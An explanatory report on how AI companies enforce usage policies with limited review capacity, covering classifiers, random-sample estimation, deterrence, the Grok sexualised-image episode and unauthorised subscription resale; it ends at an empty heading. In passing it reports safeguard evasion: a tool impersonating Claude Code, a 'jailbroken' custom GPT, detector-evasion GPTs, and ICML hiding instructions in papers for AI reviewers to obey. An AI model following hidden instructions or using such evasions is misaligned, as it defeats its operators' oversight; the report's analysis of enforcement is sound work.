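# Enforcing AI Usage Policies When Violations Are Widespread and Enforcement Capacity Is Scarce

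## What AI usage policies are and why violations outrun enforcement

A usage policy is an AI company's set of rules for what people may do with its models. Users accept it by contract when they open an account, as do firms that build products on the company's models. Such policies are older than AI. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) gives the example of public libraries, which have adopted them to stop patrons from 3D-printing swastikas and ghost guns (untraceable homemade firearms). AI developers similarly list the content they prohibit and reserve the right to limit or ban the accounts of people who generate it.

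Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. One person may have opened many of these accounts. The total includes bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude, as well as its usage policy. It also covers only the violators Anthropic caught, so the number who broke a rule could be far higher.

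### The parties and their powers

The AI company writes the policy and holds most of the evidence. Every prompt and reply on its own products passes through its computers, so it can check them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company runs several classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) alongside each conversation. Each classifier is a version of Claude set to look for a particular kind of violation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a 2022 EU law that requires online services to report how they moderate content. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, combines classifiers with blocklists, user reports and hash-matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026).

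The company can also act without going to court. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to suspend or close an account for any breach, and reserve its right to enforce later a provision it has not enforced so far. The second right matters to a company that wants to start applying a rule it has long ignored.

An AI company can see only what happens on its own service. It can't see what becomes of a text after someone copies it, and it may not know who typed a prompt that came through a deployer, a firm or developer that builds a product or service on someone else's AI model. The deployer knows its own customers, or at least their logins, and can close their accounts, but the AI company often knows only the deployer.

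OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes how OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk. If a deployer's traffic repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5, including customers who did nothing wrong. A deployer can avoid this by attaching a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user. OpenAI can then block that user alone, though the block holds only if the deployer stops the same person from signing up again. OpenAI recommends the codes but does not require them. One reason it gives developers, in *Safety best practices*, is that the codes help a deployer's own team trace and respond to abuse faster.

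OpenAI applies a similar arrangement to its most capable cybersecurity models. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access for an entire organisation that sends no identifiers. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI can suspend only one user, after human review and warnings, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Some customers have "zero data retention", meaning OpenAI does not store their requests. For them it can also block individual requests, presumably because it has less of a record to examine afterwards.

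Employers are in a stronger position than most deployers to enforce usage policies. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspace may be able to suspend their staff's access, and those on Enterprise accounts may also be able to read content and usage logs. Routers and gateways, which pass users straight through to other companies' models, are at the other extreme. OpenAI has required them to obtain its approval since 20 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that they must also meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and look into suspected violations, which in effect shifts some of the investigating from OpenAI to them.

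End users have the least power of the four parties. They are responsible for their own conduct, can report other people's, and can generally appeal if a company punishes them directly. They see their own case and little of anyone else's.

Public regulators enforce statutes, not AI companies' usage policies. The two overlap on matters such as fraud and child sexual abuse material, but companies also forbid much that is lawful in most countries, such as erotica. A regulator may have legal powers over a deployer that no AI company has, whichever company's model the deployer uses. But it does not routinely see prompts, so it relies on complaints, reports that companies must publish, and information it can demand.

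Under the DSA, national authorities can order a service to remove illegal content or hand over information. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports no such orders in 2025, and OpenAI had reported none for February to December 2024 either. The authorities may have seen nothing worth pursuing or may have used other channels, so the absence of orders is weak evidence about their capacity. Agencies around the world made 620 requests for account information without content in the first half of 2026, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. That is far fewer than the millions of accounts a company can ban in six months, and most of the requests presumably concern people the agency already knows about.

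### What the OpenAI and Anthropic policies cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their rules in November 2026. Most of the changes were clarifications, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). For instance, Anthropic gathered its scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section after finding state media outlets and commercial firms using Claude to run them, which was already prohibited.

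Anthropic's *Usage Policy* begins with prohibitions that apply to everyone, and most of them have a counterpart in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Both companies prohibit using their models to help with weapons, computer break-ins, fraud, harassment, sexual images of real people without their consent, the sexual exploitation of children, or the promotion of suicide and eating disorders. Anthropic also bans sexually explicit content, while OpenAI's list has no general rule against it for adults. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying altogether, while Anthropic's election rules target deception, such as a fabricated statement from a candidate. The same act can therefore violate one company's policy but not the other's, and the number of violators depends partly on what a company prohibits.

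Anthropic attaches conditions to high-risk uses in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and immigration status. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation must review it before it reaches the person concerned or anyone acts on it. The person concerned must also be told that AI produced it. Decisions wholly in that person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, can go ahead without the review. For machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it, and a controller that does not depend on the model must enforce limits such as those on speed and force. OpenAI similarly forbids automating high-stakes actions in such areas without human review. It also forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

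These conditions are much harder to police than the prohibitions. Anthropic's systems can examine a loan refusal that Claude drafted, but the text doesn't show whether a loan officer checked it before it went out. Similarly, both companies forbid academic cheating, but a request for an essay looks the same whether or not the teacher allows AI.

A further group of rules protects the company's control over who uses the model:

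- **Multiple accounts.** Anthropic forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, and forbids a banned user to come back through a new account or a borrowed one. OpenAI forbids individuals to share their login details or let anyone else use their account.
- **Resale.** Anthropic bars unauthorised reselling, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. It also bars use from unsupported regions, a restriction that EconoTimes reported as extending to firms that owners in those regions control. In the May 2025 version of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI forbade them to resell or lease access and allowed one person per end-user account.
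- **Training rival models.** OpenAI forbids using its models or their outputs to prepare training material for a substitute, down to supplying scores and labels, and even if someone else does the training. Evaluation, benchmarking and ordinary software development remain open. Anthropic's wording is broader: nobody may train any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission.

OpenAI says it has the training rule because outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects the company's business. The rules on accounts matter because a ban does little to stop someone who can return within the hour.

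Exceptions complicate enforcement because the same request can break a rule for one user but not for another. Anthropic lets vetted security and life-science researchers apply for adjusted safeguards and may tailor its restrictions for government customers. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case.

### Two kinds of scarcity

OpenAI used to vet applications before launch. According to its usage policy changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped registration on 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT opened to the public. From then on it would monitor for violations, using both automated and manual methods. Prior approval limits the number of deployers to what reviewers can handle. Without that limit, anyone can deploy, and cases queue for review after the violation has happened. The new approval rule for routers and gateways restores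 prior approval for one small group.

Software can do the first sorting with little staff time, but a person has to decide what a flagged conversation means, and that takes longer. For threats of violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan at scale, trained staff who read flagged activity in context, and deeper investigation of a limited subset of cases. Staff are needed because a classifier can detect a signal and miss the intent. Someone asking about a bombing may be a novelist or a frightened neighbour, and sometimes the intent becomes clear only across several conversations. In 2024, OpenAI sent warnings automatically, but staff typically reviewed violations that could lead to termination, and people also handled appeals.

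Enforcement capacity is the number of cases an enforcer can investigate, punish and review in a given time. Careful review uses it up quickly. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans, the work would take 1.9 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full time for the half-year, not counting appeals or flags that didn't lead to bans. Ten minutes is a guess, which is generous for a spam account but far too short for the novelist's case.

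A company can punish more people by reviewing each case less, but it will then flag or punish more users who broke no rule (false positives). OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may sometimes catch legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation.

Regulators are much less able to make that trade. Before a regulator can fine a lender for letting a model refuse loans unchecked, it has to hear of the practice, obtain the lender's records, establish what happened, and be ready to defend its decision in court. The shortage comes early, in finding and proving cases, so software that issued penalties faster would not relieve it.

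### How punishment deters

How well punishment deters depends on its certainty (the chance that a violator is punished), its severity (how much the punishment hurts), and its speed (how soon it follows the act). A purely rational person would multiply certainty by severity and compare the result with the gain from breaking the rule. If breaking a rule is worth $50 and a ban would cost $200, a 10% chance of a ban has an expected cost of $20, so breaking the rule is worthwhile. At 30%, the expected cost is $60, and it is not. Few people do this calculation, and they act on the risk they think they face, which may be far from the real one.

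AI companies can enforce their policies quickly, since a classifier can stop a reply before it appears. The severity of penalties varies widely. Someone who loses a free account may be able to replace it in a few minutes with a new email address, while losing access could ruin a start-up whose whole product runs on one company's model.

Specific deterrence discourages the person punished from breaking the rules again. General deterrence discourages everyone else, because they see or expect others to be punished. A ban can also work without deterring anyone, as long as it keeps the person out. AI companies look weakest at general deterrence. OpenAI notes that most of its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen directly between the company and the user. Other users never see these actions, so the punishment can deter only the person who receives it.

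An enforcer with little capacity has the greatest need for general deterrence, because it will never reach most violators individually. If a company can judge 1,000 cases properly in a month and 100,000 users are breaking a rule, spreading its effort evenly gives each of them a 1% chance of punishment that month.

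## Estimating how common violations are and whether enforcement reduces them

To calculate the 1% chance of punishment in that example, the company must know that 100,000 users are breaking the rule. Companies rarely have that number. They can count flags and bans, but neither count gives the violation rate, which is the share of users, deployers or interactions that break a given rule.

### Why flags and bans mislead

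Both counts rise when a company searches harder for violations. If it adds a classifier or hires reviewers, it will ban more accounts even if its users behave as they did before. Something similar happened on OpenAI's GPT Store, a public marketplace for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure with their own instructions, files and tools. *GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, tracked the store from March to October 2024. Removals of rule-breaking GPTs held steady except for one spike in late September, two weeks after the researchers sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 offending GPTs. By 25 September, 1,316 of those were gone. Judged by the removal count alone, abuse would seem to have surged that month.

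The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people. The payments company Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies (cited in Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*). But one account held by a deployer may serve thousands of end users.

When violations are rare, flags can also be wrong more often than right. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and 1% of them, or 100,000, break a rule. Its classifier catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90,000 violators and 99,000 of the 9.9 million innocent accounts. Under half of the 189,000 flags are right, so banning every flagged account would punish more innocent users than guilty ones.

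Now suppose a campaign halves the number of violators to 50,000. The classifier flags 45,000 of them and 99,500 innocent accounts, 144,500 in all. The number of flags has fallen by only 24%, and fewer than a third of them are now correct.

In principle, a company can estimate the violation rate from its classifier's flags. If F is the share of all accounts flagged, s the share of violators flagged and f the share of innocent accounts flagged, the violation rate is (F − f) / (s − f). In the first example, that is (1.89% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives the correct 1%. But the estimate depends heavily on f. With the same number of flags, the violation rate would be 0.44% if the classifier flagged 1.5% of innocent accounts, and 1.55% if it flagged 0.5%.

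Published research provides little evidence about those error rates. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on using language models to detect and investigate fraud. None reported calibration evidence, such as whether cases that a model scores as 80% likely to be fraud turn out to be fraud about 80% of the time. A company has to measure its own classifier's errors, which requires checking accounts the classifier did not flag.

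### Reviewing a random sample

The remedy is to have trained people review a random sample of all accounts by hand, without knowing which ones the classifier flagged. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 10,000 accounts will contain about 100 violators, and the estimate will usually land between 0.8% and 1.2%. At ten minutes an account, the review takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

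The company can estimate the violation rate more precisely with the same review hours by sampling flagged and unflagged accounts separately and then weighting each group by its true size. In the example above, reviewing 2,000 flagged accounts and 8,000 unflagged ones would cut the margin of error from about 0.2 percentage points to under 0.1. The unflagged accounts are worth reviewing even though reviewers would find only about eight violators among them, because each of those eight represents more than 1,200 violators that the classifier missed and that nothing else would reveal.

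The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long worked this way. It groups individual tax returns by features such as reported income and self-employment, then audits a random selection from each group. The sample has shrunk from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 now as the agency's resources declined, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. For tax year 2021 the IRS drew two samples. Every return had a chance of being selected for the first, a sample of 1,500 used to estimate non-compliance across the population. A model chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to produce large corrections. An enforcer that estimated its violation rate from the second kind of sample would get a figure far too high.

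Auditors also miss violations. For 2014–2016, IRS examiners found that individuals under-reported $145 billion of tax a year. The agency raised this to $278 billion by estimating what its best examiner would have found on every return. GAO noted that the adjustment may be too low, because some violations escape every examiner, or too high, because examiners may find violations that didn't occur. The IRS can't easily check, since it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

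An AI company can estimate how many violations there are, including those its reviewers miss, by having two reviewers read the same conversations independently. Suppose one finds 80 violations, the other finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 56 of the second's 70, or 80%, so the 80 violations the first reviewer found are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 100. If both reviewers overlook the same difficult cases, this estimate will be too low.

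AI companies could also measure violations more often than the IRS does. The tax estimate for 2014–2016 came out in October 2022, whereas a company could repeat its sample every month. But auditors can ask a taxpayer for receipts, and a conversation may not contain the evidence a reviewer needs. To learn whether loan officers check Claude's refusals, Anthropic would have to ask a random sample of lenders for their records. The sample would also exclude customers with zero data retention. Random review also means that staff read the conversations of people nobody suspects of anything, and this loss of privacy is a reason to keep samples no larger than necessary.

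An estimate is only useful if someone acts on it. The IRS says it uses random audits to help decide where to put its resources. Yet GAO found that the agency's plan for spending tens of billions of new dollars did not address sole proprietors, one of the largest areas of non-compliance in its own data.

### Whether a few accounts cause most violations

To measure how concentrated violations are, reviewers count each sampled account's violations over some period, rank the accounts, and calculate the share of violations that comes from the top 1% or 10%. But a sample of accounts can miss the worst offenders. If 1,000 accounts out of 10 million produced half of all violations, a sample of 10,000 accounts would contain only one of them on average, and often none. The company therefore also needs a random sample of interactions, in which heavy violators appear in proportion to their activity.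 It can trace the violations in that sample to accounts, then merge accounts that share a payment card or device.

How concentrated violations are can depend on whether a company counts builders or use. Shen and colleagues identified 2,051 rule-breaking GPTs from 1,634 builders, 92% of whom had made only one. The other 125 had made about a quarter of the GPTs. One of them published 97 in four hours, all meant to help text get past AI detectors. Banning every repeat offender would have left about three quarters of the offending GPTs in place. Use was far more concentrated. A single GPT for disguising AI-written text had about 300,000 interactions, roughly two-fifths of the total for all 2,051, so removing it would have reduced use more than removing hundreds of the others.

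### How many custom GPTs break the rules

Outside researchers have produced very different estimates for the GPT Store. Shen and colleagues tried to cover the whole store. They report that a review of 1,000 GPTs, described in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024), found eight that broke the rules. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues tested romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs in *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), and Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood assessed medical ones in *Do No Harm?* (2026).

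| Study | GPTs examined | What counted as a violation | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297, found by searching for 10,000 common English words | A forbidden purpose in the name, description or suggested prompts, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.27% |
| *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* | 1,000 with extensive usage data | A service that the reviewers judged to be against policy | 0.8% |
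| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 1,500 medical GPTs, two-thirds of them the most popular | A risk score of more than 0.45 from a language model that read the public description | 49.8% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782, found with keywords such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework" | At least one forbidden answer to five direct requests | 58.7% |

Most of the gap comes from the design of the studies. Shen and colleagues read only what builders had written in public, so they missed violating GPTs with innocent descriptions. When they scanned web domains separately, they found 446 GPTs displaying addresses that security tools classed as phishing, malware or spam. They also didn't hand-check any GPT that their model had scored below 0.5, so 0.27% is a lower bound. Reviewers confirmed only about two-thirds of the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs as violations.

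Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, asked each GPT for something forbidden. Their figure shows what GPTs will do on request, but little about how often users make such requests. It also depends on the mix of search keywords, since 98.0% of the romantic GPTs failed, compared with about two-thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones. Searching for "girlfriend" mostly turns up products whose whole purpose breaks OpenAI's rule against romantic companions. The team also tested OpenAI's underlying models and concluded that most violations came from them rather than from the builders' changes. If so, users could often still get the same answer from ordinary ChatGPT after a GPT was removed.

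The estimate for medical GPTs depends most on how one reads the rule. Ogundoyin and colleagues found OpenAI's policy vague on whether a disclaimer makes health advice acceptable, so they wrote their own criteria and had a language model apply them. By those criteria, about half of medical GPTs break the rules. People who rechecked a fifth of the results agreed with the model about 90% of the time, which supports the scoring but not the criteria. Shen and colleagues had left out health advice because the policy had become unclear. Given these different readings, the rise from 0.27% in 2024 to 49.8% in 2026 is not evidence of a trend.

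Builders seem to leave their data collection undisclosed far more often than they advertise a forbidden purpose. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 4,592 Actions, the connections through which GPTs exchange data with outside services. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected, and some collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits. None of these studies required OpenAI's logs, so a regulator could run similar tests on the AI products in its own field.

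### How common is unauthorised resale?

Hou and colleagues measured a violation that companies find hard to detect internally, in which software repackages the free access in an AI company's own apps so that other programs can use it. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 513 such projects drawing on 64 services. The researchers could read the terms of 62 of these services, and 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Of the 513 projects, 477 (93.0%) were created in 2026, including 41 in July, 78 in August, 91 in September and 84 in October.

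The researchers also checked a random sample of 100 projects that their search had excluded and found two that belonged in the count. They had excluded about 4,500 in all, so they may have missed about 90, though that estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two cases. The count also omits private projects and those on other sites.

The growth is probably real but may be smaller than 93.0%, since projects that owners deleted before November 2026 can't appear in the data. Counting projects also doesn't measure how many people use them. Some projects are copies of others, and of the 199 that the team could follow for three months after their first month, more than half received no further changes. Ten projects had 89.0% of all the stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while the median project had one. Stars measure interest rather than traffic, so a company can't use the study to estimate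 how much of its free capacity goes to resale.

### Testing an enforcement campaign

Once a company has estimated a baseline violation rate from a random sample, it can test whether enforcement lowers that rate. Simply comparing rates before and after enforcement is unreliable. Suppose a company starts punishing academic cheating in May and the violation rate falls from 4.0% to 2.5% by July. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because students go on holiday.

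A staggered rollout separates the effect of enforcement from changes that would have happened anyway. The company randomly divides accounts into groups and begins enforcing in one group each month, leaving one group untouched until the end. Each month it also draws a new random sample from every group, and reviewers apply the same written definition of a violation without knowing which group an account is in. If the violation rate falls from 4.0% to 3.4% in the untouched group and from 4.0% to 2.5% in the first group, the effect of enforcement is 0.9 percentage points rather than 1.5.

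Random assignment should usually be by organisation, school or country rather than by account, because people talk to their colleagues and one person may have accounts in two groups. If users in the untouched group hear about the bans and start complying, the comparison will miss this general deterrence and understate the effect of enforcement. Some rules, such as those against child sexual abuse material, should be enforced in every group, but a company could still test an additional measure by introducing it in some groups before others.

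These tests need far fewer reviews to detect large effects than small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, a company needs to review about 4,700 accounts in each group. For a fall from 1% to 0.8%, it needs about 35,000 per group. At ten minutes per account, reviewing each group would take three or four people a year. A company that can review only the smaller sample should say beforehand that it is looking for a large fall, and should not treat an unclear result as success.

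### Checking where violators go

A lower violation rate may only mean that violators have moved. The company can first check for re-entry, where a banned user returns through a new, borrowed or bought account. It can use payment cards, devices and phone numbers to link new accounts to old ones, then compare how many linked accounts appear in the enforced and untouched groups. Shen and colleagues found five builders who published a replacement after OpenAI removed a rule-breaking GPT. One lost "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" and published "Vortex GPT" within days. The researchers could match only builders who kept the same account, so they would have missed anyone who returned under a new one.

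Moves to another provider are harder to track because no company sees its competitors' logs. Repeated counts by outside researchers would help. If one service shut out the resale projects, for instance, researchers could check whether the same projects added another service the next month. Providers could also compare samples if they first agreed on how to define the violation.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so there is no account to ban and no log to sample. The only evidence of misuse is its results, such as scam websites, fake images and complaints from victims. If a company's own violation rate halves while the number of scam sites holds steady, its enforcement may have moved fraudsters to other tools without reducing fraud. This evidence is weak, because many other things affect the number of scams. The company may still have protected its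 own service, and some of the fraudsters who left may now be using a worse tool or one with fewer safeguards.

### Signs that enforcement is failing

The clearest warning that enforcement isn't working is a sampled violation rate that stays flat while bans rise. Either the extra bans aren't changing behaviour, or new violators are arriving as fast as the company removes old ones. If flags fall but reviewers find more violations among unflagged accounts, users have probably learned what the classifier looks for. Rising shares of wrong flags and successful appeals are also bad signs. If a company searches one group more heavily, it may find more violations there only because it searched more, so it should judge the campaign by the random sample alone. It should also keep sampling for some months after the campaign ends, because a drop in violations that ends with the campaign may not justify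 the capacity used.

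## Deciding which rules to enforce and which to change

Before spending more enforcement capacity on a rule that many people break, a company should find out why they break it. Some know the rule and expect to get away with it, and punishment may change their minds. Bans alone do little about other causes. The product may carry out forbidden requests as readily as permitted ones, or the permitted way to meet a legitimate need may cost far more. The rule may also forbid something most users think is harmless, or something the company cannot check.

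### Five possible responses

Enforcing the rule as it stands makes sense when violations do serious harm and the company can tell violators from everyone else. It also uses more enforcement capacity than any other response.

Removing or restricting a feature works best when one design choice produces most of the violations. An engineering change reaches every user at once, and nobody has to read the cases one by one. But people who used the feature properly lose it too.

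Opening a lawful route works for users who have a legitimate purpose and would accept a price or conditions. Rewriting the rule makes sense when it forbids more than it needs to. In February 2021, OpenAI specified that developers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. Its current policy drops that ban and prohibits spam, deceit and impersonation, whatever the tool. It isn't clear whether widespread violations prompted the change, but reviewers can now ignore people who use a model to write honest tweets.

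The company can also keep the rule and say openly that it will act only on complaints or in the worst cases. This encourages some extra violations. If the company instead quietly ignores the rule, people who don't know this will go on complying, but they may find out and then doubt that the company means its other rules.

### Sorting rules by harm

The choice depends mostly on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. A company can refund a customer or restore an account, but it can't recall an image that thousands of people have copied.

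| Harm | Examples | Response when cases exceed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme and irreversible | Child sexual abuse material; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | Act on every detected case, and restrict the feature if reviewers fall behind |
| Serious and hard to undo | Sexualised images of real adults; fraud | Block by default and investigate the most harmful cases |
| Mostly financial and repairable | Automated tools running on flat-rate subscriptions | Change the price or the product, and act against sellers before buyers |
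| Small, or dependent on facts the company can't see | Homework help; polishing a peer review | Leave individual cases to the school or journal |

To act on every detected case, the company blocks the output and has a person check the flag. Only confirmed cases lead to a ban and, where appropriate, a report. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports. Anthropic also reports to the authorities when a child may be at imminent risk. One missed case in the top row can do more harm than thousands in the bottom row, so a large caseload is a reason to move reviewers to it from other work.

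### Grok and the sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot with a public account there, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

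The reporters used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a slightly longer period, in which Grok produced 4.6 million images, according to The Independent. It classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, which implies just over three million in total. Its definition included people in swimwear, so some of those images were probably lawful. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, though sampling error alone means the number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

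X first threatened users, promising consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, in an early January statement quoted in *Ofcom investigates Elon Musk's X over Grok AI sexual deepfakes* (Cress and McMahon, 2026). Even if X had already found all 23,000 images of children, spending ten minutes on each would have taken more than 40 people working eight hours a day for the 11 days the sample covered. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X's own moderators could have helped, but Grok would already have published the images they were working through.

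X then changed the product, limiting Grok's image creation on X to paying users on 8 January. Conger and colleagues reported that this cut the number of images significantly, though some of the fall might have happened anyway as the novelty wore off. The following week, X said that nobody could use Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing.

The changes also left gaps. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate swimwear images of real people on 15 January. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private. Reuters found that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

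Regulators opened cases quickly but have been slow to finish them. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had all begun investigations by 22 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case on 12 January, two days before X's second set of restrictions, so official pressure may have hastened those restrictions. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By mid-October it had not reached even a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It did discover that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X, which X fixed at once. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on illegal content. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in December.

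Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make such images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes the agreed text as covering both systems sold for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A regulator can therefore examine one company's safeguards, where it might otherwise have had to pursue huge numbers of users. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban, because the DSA already required X to assess such risks. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk.

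### Anthropic and third-party tools

Anthropic's rule against running outside software on consumer subscriptions protects its computing capacity and revenue more than anyone's safety, so it had more freedom to change the rule. Subscriptions cost a flat $20 to $200 a month in early 2026, while developers who connect software through the company's programming interface (API) pay for what they use. OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, avoided API charges by identifying itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, the company's own coding tool. One user quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* said a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of computing at API prices.

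Anthropic blocked such tools on 9 January 2026, without warning or a transition period, according to a critical commentary on Garry's List. The company said outside tools caused bugs it could not diagnose. A single change on its servers reached every user of these tools, so it did not have to judge users one by one. Its filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and it began reversing those bans. Demand continued, though. OpenCode started selling a $200 plan that reportedly used the API, and said it would work with OpenAI to let people use their OpenAI subscriptions in OpenCode.

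In April, Anthropic stopped customers from using their subscriptions to power OpenClaw, which runs AI agents continuously, and offered pay-as-you-go billing instead. It said it had to manage capacity and was prioritizing customers of its own products and API (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). In May it announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools, and Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes customers' angry response. On 15 June it paused that plan and left outside apps drawing on ordinary subscription limits (Anthropic, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, 2026). In October it added monthly API credits to several plans.

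The rules in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* now mainly restrict developers, who may not offer Claude logins in their own apps or route their users' requests through subscriptions. Anthropic has far fewer parties to police under these rules than under a rule against every subscriber who tries an outside tool. But the company took most of a year to arrive at them, and customers had trouble complying while the rules kept changing.

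### Approving some users in advance

Security professionals often need help that looks like an attack, such as checking whether a software flaw is really exploitable. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets them apply for fewer interruptions. Applicants identify themselves, describe their work and attest to their security controls, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Of the three tiers of access, individuals can apply only for Defense. An earlier version of the terms also required customers to let Anthropic retain their data. Some uses, including developing ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment), stay blocked for everyone. A verified user who thinks the system has blocked permitted work can ask for a review, according to a September letter from Anthropic (2026). The company has a similar programme for life scientists.

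Verification can make the remaining flags more reliable. In the earlier example, 48% of the classifier's flags were right. If half of the 99,000 innocent accounts it flagged belonged to professionals who obtained approval, and the classifier stopped flagging them, that share would rise to 65%. The company would also have a named person to contact if an approved account behaved strangely.

Vetting takes staff time too, and a self-taught researcher may struggle to document legitimate work. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the programme to the checks banks run on customers, which are stricter for those they consider high-risk. Approved accounts are also worth stealing, so a company has to keep monitoring them.

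### Rules that are nearly impossible to police

Whether a student has broken OpenAI's ban on academic dishonesty depends on rules that OpenAI can't see. According to the University of Southern California's *Faculty Guidance*, for example, instructors decide how students may use AI in their courses. OpenAI could say openly that it leaves enforcement against individual students to their universities, and act against services that advertise cheating, such as the custom GPTs for disguising AI-written text. Those services describe their purpose in public, so reviewers don't have to guess what a student's teacher allows.

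Scientific conferences have a similar problem with peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers. Some allow reviewers to use AI to polish their prose but not to write the substance. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether software could tell the difference. They took reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written, and had AI models polish some of them and write other reviews from scratch. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught 98.3% and 95.8% of the wholly AI-written reviews. But they also labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished ones as AI-written, although such policies allow polishing.

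NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. A 3% error rate could produce up to 2,250 false accusations, though only if every reviewer had written an honest review and then polished it with AI. Saha and colleagues also question a detection company's widely reported estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at another conference, ICLR 2026. That figure probably includes reviews that AI only helped with, so some apparent violators may have followed the rules.

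A total ban on AI would remove these false accusations because polishing a review with AI would itself be a violation, although many polished reviews would go undetected. It would also forbid harmless help, which matters most to reviewers writing in a second language. In 2026, ICML, another AI conference, hid instructions in the submitted papers telling any AI model to work a secret marker into its review. The marker is stronger evidence than writing style because it shows that a reviewer gave the paper itself to a model, but a reviewer who spots the instructions can delete them.

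### Leniency for people who come forward

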